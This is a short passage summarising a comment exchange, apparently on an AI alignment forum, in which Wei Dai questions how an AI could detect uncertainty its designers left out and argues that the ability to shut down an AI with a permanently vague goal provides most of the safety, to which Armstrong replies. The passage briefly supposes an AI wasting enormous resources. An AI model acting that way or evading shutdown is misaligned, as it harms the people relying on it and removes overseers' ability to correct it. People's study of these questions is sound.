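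Wei Dai, another commenter, asks how the AI would find an uncertainty that its designers left out. If they tell it with complete confidence that a certain kind of event doesn't matter, it has no reason to doubt them. He also argues that an AI with a permanently vague goal could waste enormous resources unless people could shut it down, in which case the ability to shut it down would provide most of the safety. Armstrong replies that his broader proposal is still underdeveloped, and his main point is that the problem can be overcome in some circumstances.
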